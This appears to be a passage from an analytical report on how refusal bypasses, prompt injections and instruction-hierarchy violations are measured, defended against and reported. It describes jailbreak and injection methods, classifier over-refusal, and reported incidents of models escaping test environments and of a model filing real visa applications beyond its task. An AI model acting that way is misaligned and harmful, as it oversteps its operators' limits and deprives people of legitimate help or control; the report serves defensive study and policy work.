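GPT-4o mini, one of the models OpenAI had trained on the hierarchy, scored 95.5 at protecting its system prompt but zero when an outsider's instruction arrived through a tool. The tool task was somewhat hard for the model even without a conflicting instruction, but it still scored 59.0 in that case, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the zero. A company that took the 95.5 as a sign of general resistance and gave the model access to email would have made a serious mistake.

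The averages hide this. GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen-2 differ by only 3.5 points overall, but GPT-4o mini was far better at resisting hostile users, and Qwen-2 was far better at ignoring the outsider. Six of the nine tasks in the average also involve conflicts without an attacker. GPT-4o averaged 63 on those six and 83 on the other three, so its overall score of 70 is a poor measure of security.

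Some of IHEval's other results support the shared-cause argument. Across models, the wording of an instruction had a large effect regardless of who gave it. In one task, the system prompt asked for the verbs in a passage and the user asked for something else. The average score fell from 31.8 to 9.3 when the user's request was worded more strictly. A model that reliably ranked instructions by source would not have been affected. Stating the ranking in the system prompt didn't help much, and GPT-4o's score on the tool tasks fell from 63.2 to 56.0 when it was included. These models lacked a reliable ranking, as Wallace and colleagues had argued, and this showed in many kinds of conflict. But it didn't make the models equally weak in every kind.

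IHEval leaves out jailbreaks, so it can't show whether models that do well on its tests also resist jailbreaks. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval also supplies the tool calls and their results ready-made. The model never chooses its own actions in a mailbox that changes as it works, so its tool-use scores may not carry over to a real agent.

### Training results from 2025 and 2026

Later training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about whether the user's request conflicts with the system prompt. Another model rewrites half of the user prompts to create conflicts, and the trained model should reject only the conflicting parts and help with the rest.

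OpenAI's own dataset, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), includes new attacks created during training. The team wrote simple higher-ranked instructions, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. An attacking model then wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make the model being trained break these instructions, and tested and revised each one within a fixed budget. A short program checked whether the answer obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. The team excluded jailbreaks because no such program can reliably judge them. It also added harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model couldn't earn its reward by refusing everything.

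The resulting version of GPT-5 Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents the work as support for the shared-cause argument. It attributes forbidden content, leaks of private information and injections to "the same root cause": the model may follow the wrong instruction.

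The separate tests show how far the gains carried over. Conflicts between system and developer, as noted earlier, didn't improve at all. Expressed as failure rates, some of the other results are:

| Test | Before | After | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attacking the hierarchy tasks | 36.2% | 11.7% | 68% |
| Unsafe answers, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% | 89% |
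| OpenAI's internal injection test | 56% | 0% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, an outside test | 12% | 9% | 25% |

The improvement on unsafe answers is impressive because the training contained no jailbreaks and the model stayed about as helpful as before. It is much better evidence of carry-over than the 2024 result, where the trained model became more suspicious of harmless requests. But the model had a written safety policy in its system prompt, so unsafe requests conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction. The result shows that hierarchy training helps a model enforce a policy it has been given, but it is weaker evidence about refusals that depend only on what the model learned in earlier training.

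The two injection tests gave different results. The internal one is a fixed set of attacks, and the trained model resisted all or nearly all of them. On CyberSecEval 2, which Guo and colleagues describe as covering both hierarchy conflicts and injections, the model improved only slightly. The remaining attacks in CyberSecEval 2 may be harder, or the internal test may resemble the training more closely. Either way, no test's reduction in failures would have predicted the reductions on the others.

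The human attackers are a better test than any fixed set of attacks because they could adapt. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people and typically divided a $510 bounty among those who succeeded at each combination of model and task type. The attackers made an average of 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one, so the lower success rate isn't due to less effort. But their tasks came from the same dataset as the training, so this result is about the hierarchy itself and gives little information about injections or jailbreaks.

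Refusing more can also look like carry-over. When the team left out the harmless requests that look forbidden, the model's average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, and its safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but its helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Someone who saw only the attack results would have preferred this worse model.

### The email assistant under a strict ranking

Guo and colleagues define the ranking precisely enough to apply it to the email assistant. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the parties in order of rank, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy party i's instructions. Then

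Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each party narrows the model's choice, unless its instructions would leave no choice at all, in which case the model ignores them.

The developer limits summaries to a hundred words. A summary that short can't include every detail of a long thread, so the model should ignore the user's request for every detail, and the six-hundred-word summary is a violation. The cruel message, as under the PIAtlas definition, breaks none of the developer's instructions, so the formula allows it. The formula would also allow it if there were no system prompt, because the request would then be the only constraint.

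The newsletter is the most awkward case because a summary can put it first and still cover all the new mail in under a hundred words. Nobody's instructions conflict, so under the formula the assistant should do what the shop wants. The formula counts only the least harmful of the three events, the overlong summary, as a violation.

OpenAI can reasonably answer the cruel-message example by pointing out that its models always have root rules, even with an empty system prompt, so a serious refusal bypass does break the ranking. In a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb, which a fixed safety boundary forbids. Other refusals rest on weaker rules. OpenAI says the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse has less authority than the user's request. Whether a cruel message to a colleague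 violates the hierarchy therefore depends on which rule covers it and how high that rule ranks, which someone counting incidents from outside may not know.

This reply also makes the shared-cause claim harder to test. If every refusal a laboratory trains into a model counts as a standing instruction, any forbidden answer is a hierarchy violation by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. This definition can also hide differences between mistakes. The model that writes abuse as dialogue for a play may rank the safety policy correctly but fail to notice that it applies. Training the model to rank instructions better would not necessarily fix this. *IH-Benchmark* defines hierarchy failures more carefully, counting an attack as one only when the resulting behaviour conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction.

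For the newsletter, the solution is to give the shop no authority, as the Model Spec does. This differs from ranking the shop last, because the lowest-ranked party's instructions still count when nobody objects, and a stranger's shouldn't count even then. Wallace and colleagues made this distinction in practice when they trained their model never to follow instructions on web pages, but to judge whether each user instruction fitted the higher-ranked ones. An assistant that is too strict with its user refuses legitimate requests, whereas being too strict with newsletters rarely causes problems for anyone except the shop.

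One could instead count the newsletter as conflicting with the user's implicit wish for a summary ordered by importance, since the Model Spec tells models to respect the intent behind instructions as well as their wording. Someone would first have to infer that intent, and two people reading the same log could easily disagree about it.

### Whether a shared cause justifies a shared count

The shared-cause argument is partly right. Models do confuse sources of authority, and training them to rank sources better has reduced several kinds of failure at once, so laboratories have good reason to work on these failures together. Risk estimates should still count them separately. Clean water prevents both cholera and typhoid, but doctors count the cases separately because the patients need different treatment.

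A single count of failures can mislead when the failure rates don't rise and fall together, or when some failures do much more damage than others. GPT-5 Mini's rates didn't move together, since the same training eliminated the failures on one test and left them unchanged on another. The damage also differs widely for any assistant that can both exceed a word limit and give an attacker access to a mailbox.

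Conflicts without an attacker are a particular problem for a combined count because they are so common. OpenAI illustrates its ranking with a maths tutor that should help without giving away answers, and a student who asks for the answer "pretty please". Suppose an email assistant handles 10,000 such ordinary conflicts in a month and gets 2% of them wrong, and also reads 50 hostile emails and obeys 20% of them. That makes 200 ordinary failures and 10 successful attacks, for a total of 210 hierarchy violations. If an update halves the ordinary failures but doesn't affect the attacks, the total falls to 110. The company could report a 48% improvement even though attacks succeed as often as before.

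The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec lists harmful instructions from users and developers as one category of risk. Malicious instructions hidden in a website fall into another, together with misunderstandings such as deleting all of a user's files when he asked the assistant to clean up his desktop. These categories may have changed, since Mowshowitz's review of the 2026 edition has a section on its new risk taxonomy. But in 2025, OpenAI used a single chain of command without putting all harms in a single category.

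A laboratory can use a combined hierarchy score to help decide whether to keep a new training method. It can run the same tests before and after and compare the averages, provided it also checks each pair of ranks and the rate of unnecessary refusals. A buyer still needs the separate results, because its exposure and losses differ from one failure to another.

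## Defences that work against one failure and not another

Training a model to rank its instructions can reduce several kinds of failure, though unevenly. Two other defences are more specialised. Classifiers that screen conversations for prohibited content make refusal bypasses much harder, and a system design called CaMeL stops untrusted text from determining an agent's actions. Either one can sharply lower a company's pooled attack success rate while leaving the company just as exposed to the other attack, which may be the one it worries about.

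### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

A classifier here is a separate AI model that estimates how likely a conversation is to contain prohibited content. If the estimate is too high, the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains these models from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

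A model without safety training writes requests for every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The team translates and rewords these examples, disguises some with known jailbreak techniques, and has a model invent further attacks. It adds harmless requests collected from contractors so that the classifier learns not to block everything that mentions chemistry. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through.

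Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on automated jailbreaks that sought chemical weapons information using techniques left out of training. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

People had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000, in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten of the test's questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the human testing results and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged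 that a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

The starting rate of 86% also depends on the attacks. On a sample of the human attackers' requests, a model with only its ordinary safety training failed about 14% of the time, and the prototype's two classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues think the starting rate was low because people had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The classifiers cut failures by roughly 95% in both tests, but a company that added a starting rate to its injection results would get a very different total depending on which test the rate came from.

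### The 2026 version

Attackers found ways around the first generation of classifiers, such as splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in disguised language that a classifier could not interpret without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. To save computation, a lightweight probe of the guarded model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger classifier.

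| | Earlier design, rebuilt for comparison | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Serious vulnerabilities found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
| Extra computation (earlier design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the usual detail. The number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts is a useful measure of how hard attackers have to work, but it isn't an attack success rate, and averaging the two would be meaningless.

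The new design certainly saves computation, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. At the earlier design's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The two systems also guarded different models. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when the new design is compared with the rebuilt earlier one.

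Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to more subjects, with more false alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and an older model answered instead. This figure counts sessions, so it can't be compared with the 0.05% of requests. Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. In August the company rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the older model by about 85%. Any jailbreak or refusal rate quoted for Fable 5 therefore needs a date as well as the model's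 name.

### Why a forwarded email gets through

Suppose a thief sends the kind of email that Willison worried about in 2024, asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. A classifier trained on a weapons constitution has no basis for flagging it, because sales figures aren't prohibited and forwarding information is a routine request. The email is an attack only because the instruction comes from the thief instead of the user, and a list of forbidden topics doesn't cover who sent an instruction.

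The classifiers Anthropic described for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). None of these categories includes ordinary office tasks that an attacker gets a model to do through prompt injection. Anthropic uses other safeguards against injection and reports separate tests of them in its system cards.

A content classifier stops some injections. If a stranger's email asked for weapons instructions to appear in the summary, the classifier could block the summary, since that content is forbidden whoever asks for it. But it would miss some refusal bypasses, such as the cruel message written as dialogue for a play, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic could write a constitution for harassment, but it would have to let playwrights write cruel dialogue. A low success rate for jailbreaks about chemical weapons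 is therefore not evidence that refusal bypasses in general rarely succeed.

### CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It leaves the model as it is and changes the software around it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

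1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The planning model never sees the email.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
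4. Before the reminder goes out, a permission rule checks the recipient. If the address is already known and trusted, the software sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

The division between planner and reader comes from a design that Willison proposed in 2023. It prevents a stranger from adding an action, because the program is finished before the reader opens the email. CaMeL's designers pointed out that a hostile email could still make the reader return the wrong address, which would send the reminder to the attacker. The records and permission rules deal with this second problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the first attack as aimed at the agent's control flow (the actions it takes) and the second as aimed at its data flow (the data those actions use).

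Now suppose the user of our assistant asks for a summary of new mail. The plan is to fetch the messages, summarise them and display the result. The thief's email can't get anything forwarded, because the plan has no forwarding step. But the shop's newsletter may still appear first, because its hidden line can influence the model that writes the summary, and displaying text to the user breaks no permission rule. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, likewise object that CaMeL does not inspect the final output, so a planted instruction can mislead the user instead of the software. CaMeL therefore stops the theft but not the promotion. Most companies would accept that, so a test that counted both attacks simply as injections would understate how well CaMeL protects them.

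Someone also has to write the permission rules and keep them up to date, and the user has to approve whatever the rules don't settle. Willison worries that users who get too many approval requests will start saying yes to all of them.

### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the usual test for defences of this kind. It simulates workspaces, bank accounts, travel sites and team chats, and pairs each of 97 user tasks with the attackers' goals for the same setting, which gives 629 cases. A program then inspects the simulated accounts to measure how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, how many it completes without harmful side effects during an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Every attack arrives in data that a tool returns, so an AgentDojo attack success rate measures only third-party injection.

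According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate at 67% and say many of the failures occur because it treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They would let an agent read a calendar after a basic check but require strict approval for a bank transfer.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give more detailed results. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents that pass work to one another, and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models:

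| Model | Tasks completed, no attack and no CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 67.6% | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The team switched off the permission rules, so the improvement comes entirely from separating planning from reading. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had copied a stranger's text into its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. No attack succeeded once the team made the agents pass data separately from instructions.

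The average reduction from 12.9% to 0.2% comes almost entirely from two older models. GPT-5.5 had no failures for CaMeL to prevent, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might well succeed against the model. Flash Lite's 2.1% doesn't make it a safe choice either, because it completed barely a quarter of its users' tasks, and Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that weak models often fail at the attacker's task too.

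On another benchmark, where several agents cooperate on professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. A company using GPT-5.5 would thus complete measurably fewer tasks in return for a benefit that can't be measured on AgentDojo. CaMeL might still be worth using, because a model that resists every known attack may fail against a new one, whereas CaMeL's separation holds whatever the stranger's email contains, provided the software has no gaps like the one between agents.

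The mix of cases can change even in a benchmark limited to one kind of failure. AgentDojo's workspace setting had six attacker goals in 2024 and fourteen in the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used. Each goal is paired with 40 workspace tasks, so the setting's share of all cases rose from 38% to 59%. An overall AgentDojo rate from 2026 therefore gives more weight to email and calendar attacks than one from 2024.

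### The user whom CaMeL trusts

CaMeL trusts only the user's request, and it protects the user's intentions even when they are bad. If a user asks for a cruel message to a colleague, written as a play, the planning model plans a draft and displays it. No third-party text is involved, and no permission rule forbids showing a user what he asked for. If he also wants the message sent, the colleague's address is probably on the trusted list. Any refusal has to come from the underlying model's training, as it would without CaMeL.

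Tallam and Miller see this trust as a gap for another reason: an innocent user can pass on an attacker's text. If the user pastes in a paragraph from a hostile website, one of the routes Greshake and colleagues listed, the planning model will treat it as part of the user's instructions.

CaMeL can prevent some hierarchy violations but not others. It doesn't stop a model from writing a six-hundred-word summary when the limit is a hundred words, because that limit applies to text rather than to a tool. But a developer can write a rule against sending messages without asking first as a permission check on the sending tool, and the rule then holds even if the model fails to follow the system prompt.

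### Banning the account

Companies can also act against people who misuse their products, but they have to find them first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate each conversation after it answers, noting any potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, these ratings caught 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high-priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 94% figure doesn't account for misuse that both systems missed. At that false-positive rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags, so a company that banned people because of a flag alone would ban many who had done nothing wrong.

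Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such attacks.

A ban limits how many times an attacker can try. If the company closes an account after 20 tries, an attack that works on 1% of tries has only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 98% for the 392 tries in the earlier example. With five accounts, the attacker's chance rises to 63%, but opening each one takes time and perhaps money. A laboratory test in which nobody bans the testers would not measure this benefit.

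The shop that sent the newsletter has no account to close, and the only account in the conversation belongs to the user, who is the victim. If a stranger's email asked for something dangerous and the conversation was flagged, a careless reviewer could even ban the person who received the email. The user's email provider could block the shop's address, but the provider is usually another company with its own records and its own definition of abuse.

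### The pooled rate after a fix

In this invented example, a company tests its system with 100 attacks of each kind, trying each attack once. The refusal bypasses are all attempts to get content that the classifier covers, the injections are all attempts to make the system take an action, and the hierarchy violations all concern wording or length.

| Remedy | Refusal bypass | Third-party injection | Hierarchy violation | Pooled rate |
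|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20.0% |
| Content classifier | 3% | 20% | 10% | 11.0% |
| CaMeL-style design | 30% | 1% | 10% | 13.7% |
| Account bans | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20.0% |

The classifier does almost nothing for the email assistant, because injections succeed as often as before, yet it looks like the best defence because it cuts the pooled rate almost in half. With the losses assumed earlier (100 units for a successful injection and 1 for a bypass), 100 attempts of each kind cause 2,030 units of harm without any defence, leaving aside the hierarchy violations. The classifier reduces this to 2,003 and the CaMeL-style design to 130. For the public chatbot without tools, an injection does no harm and a bypass causes 10 units, so the classifier reduces the harm from 300 to 30 and the CaMeL-style design leaves it at 300.

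Bans look useless in the table only because each attack gets a single try.

### Defences meant to cover several failures

Some recent defences try to handle more than one failure with a single component. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model just before an agent uses a tool. Its tests include injection benchmarks, such as AgentDojo, and AgentHarm, in which users openly ask an agent for help with fraud, cybercrime or harassment. A shared check is sensible there because a fraudulent payment is harmful whether a user or a stranger ordered it. But a cruel message that only appears on the screen involves no tool, so the check runs too late or never. The benchmarks are separate, so a buyer can ask for each result on its own.

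Other researchers train one detector to recognise injections and jailbreaks as a single class of hostile text. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several such detectors in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* and found that none was best in every setting. Larger language models did best overall, but a simple word-based detector stayed competitive on a test with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Akinrele and Gowda also warn that a detector can rank hostile prompts above harmless ones well on average and still be useless in practice if it misses too many attacks when set to raise few false alarms. An email assistant and a public chatbot receive such different harmless text that one threshold is unlikely to suit both.

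Restricting what an agent can do gives some protection whoever the attacker is. For example, an assistant that can't send mail won't send it for a thief or for a malicious user. OWASP's advice to limit the damage rests on the same idea. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that proposes agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks.

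A company can also combine specialised defences. Tallam and Miller, who work for SentinelAI, propose adding two screens to CaMeL, one for the user's prompt and one for the final output. They report that the prompt screen adds less than five milliseconds in internal tests, but give no attack success rate for the combined system. In the invented example, using both the classifier and the CaMeL-style design would lower the pooled rate to 4.7% if neither interfered with the other.

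The drawbacks of such a combination would be very uneven. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refuse about one request in 2,000 and add roughly 1% to the computation, while in the test with several agents, even the strongest models failed at more than a tenth of their tasks because of CaMeL. The email firm may well accept that loss to keep strangers away from its mail, but the operator of a chatbot without tools would give up useful work to prevent an attack that can't harm the chatbot.

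## What a shared reporting scheme would need

A company can choose sensibly between a content classifier and a design like CaMeL only if somebody reports refusal bypasses and injections separately. Several organisations already record part of the information the company would need. Benchmarks describe tests, flaw reports describe weaknesses, and incident laws cover serious harm. None alone gives buyers figures they can compare across companies and kinds of attack.

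### Plain and disguised requests in one benchmark

In October 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, released a jailbreak test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the usual confusion by distinguishing hazards, attacks and risk. A hazard is a kind of harm, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy. An attack is the technique someone uses to bring it about, such as role-play. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity. The benchmark reports results by hazard and by attack but doesn't estimate risk, because it has no data on how often people try each attack or how much damage a successful attack does.

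The team sent 264 plain requests for harmful content, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, to eight models with downloadable weights. They then disguised the same requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent them again under the same settings. A panel of AI judges gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gave usable help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale made the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemned a crime and then explained how to commit it still counted as unsafe.

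The main result is what the team calls the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to disguised requests

| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, disguised | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
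| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

An ordinary attack success rate would include only the disguised requests, so violent crimes and sexual content would look about equally well protected. When asked plainly, however, the models almost always refused to help with violence but often produced sexual content. Disguising the requests made the models more likely to help with violence, but no more likely to produce sexual content. Comparing plain and disguised requests would also have exposed the problem with Chu and colleagues' adult-content requests, many of which succeeded without any jailbreak.

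Hardly any of the models had a gap close to the average of 7.57 points. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the disguises, failed to understand them, or gave answers that confused the judges.

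Each hazard has only 192 answers to plain requests (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three answers. The judges' errors are a bigger problem. On a sample that people had labelled, the judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judges would then flag about 37.9% of answers even if every answer were safe, and the benchmark reported only 18.65% as unsafe. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than most. Correcting the result with these error rates and the formula given earlier would produce a true rate below zero. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise, and have more confidence in the grades, which compare each model with a reference model.

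The benchmark covers single messages from a user to a model without tools, so it measures only refusal bypass. Its paired design would also suit the other failures. For example, a tester could give an email assistant the same mailbox with and without a hidden instruction, and use the runs without it to measure how often the assistant sends mail to the wrong person when nobody is attacking it.

### Flaw reports, severity scores and shared incidents

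Outsiders who find a problem in a company's model often have no standard way to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes one. Its AI flaw report asks for the system and version, a description of the flaw, the policy it violates, the people it affects, and estimates of its severity and prevalence. The report covers safety as well as security, so it can include the cruel message, a kind of flaw that vulnerability databases usually leave out. The policy question is particularly useful because it shows whether an attack broke a laboratory's content rule or a developer's word limit. The prevalence estimate is the weak point, because a researcher whose attack worked on two of five tries can only guess how often the flaw affects other users. That guess is of little use without the number of tries and the method of judging them.

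Longpre and colleagues also want a coordinating centre to pass reports to every company whose model may share a flaw, which would help companies repair their models. But the scheme would need to give each flaw a single ID number. Otherwise, a jailbreak that works on five companies' models would be counted five times.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System helps decide which flaws to fix first. Its 2025 draft for agents averages a flaw's CVSS score with a second score out of ten for features that make an agent more dangerous, such as autonomy, memory and tool use. A multiplier then adjusts for how easily attackers can exploit the flaw. Leaving the multiplier aside, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 gets 6 in a simple assistant that scores 3 for these features, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 6 gets 7.5 in an agent that scores 9. It makes sense to count tools, since a fooled assistant can do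 only what its tools allow. But a shared record should keep both scores, because somebody who sees only the 7.5 can't tell whether to repair the flaw or take away the tools.

MITRE started an AI incident-sharing programme in 2024, in which organisations submit incidents and receive anonymised reports from others. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to contribute, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the counts. If both the victim and the software's maker report the same theft, and the programme removes their names, a reader may count it twice.

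Some AI companies also share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), their agreement covers national security and public safety risks and has three categories: exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. A jailbreak that gets help with weapons and an injection that takes over an agent could both count as exploitable flaws, but the newsletter is too trivial to qualify.

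### Reporting duties after the summer of 2026

Governments became more interested in incident reports after a series of accidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. As Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. The number of known cases therefore depends heavily on how closely companies watch their agents.

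Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, summarise the existing duties. No federal law clearly requires American companies to report an escape, so the main rules come from the states and the European Union:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
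| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |

According to Fischer and Presta, no escape so far has clearly met the states' definition. This is a poor start for a law that its supporters value as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the government ways to check their claims, partly so that later laws can be based on better information. It also concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

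In Europe, lawyers disagree about what counts as a serious incident. The definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably excludes the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient.

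These thresholds make sense for deciding when to call in investigators, but they don't produce figures a buyer could use to estimate everyday risk, because the newsletter, the cruel message and most thefts of private mail fall well below them. The laws also focus on the companies that build the most advanced models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that incident reporting has to include openly available models and widely used agents as well. Those agents probably include many email assistants, since small companies can build them on somebody else's model.

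The US government has started work on a broader reporting process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report them. Its remit includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so whoever designs the form will have to decide whether to record each of these separately.

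A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary advice that draws the clearest official boundary yet. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as a case where an agent significantly oversteps its operator's limits through "uninstructed actions". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A footnote adds that actions resulting from a prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident.

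In one example of a control incident, Anthropic asked one of its models to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody had told it to do so. If the model had been following a hidden instruction on a web page, the State Department would have received the same applications, but the agencies would have classified the event differently.

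The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A company can protect an agent from strangers' text and still have an agent that breaks its limits unprompted. But only someone with the agent's logs can tell the two events apart. A government that collects reports only of control incidents will learn little about injections. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report that covers both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It lists sharing incident information and clarifying responsibilities as future work.

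GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, criticises both the American and the European rules. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold, and the EU requires neither an independent outside investigation nor that developers routinely share the lessons with one another. Kara recommends that governments

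- include near misses
- include incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of the most serious cases
- require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent
- specify which data companies must keep
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- make companies plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

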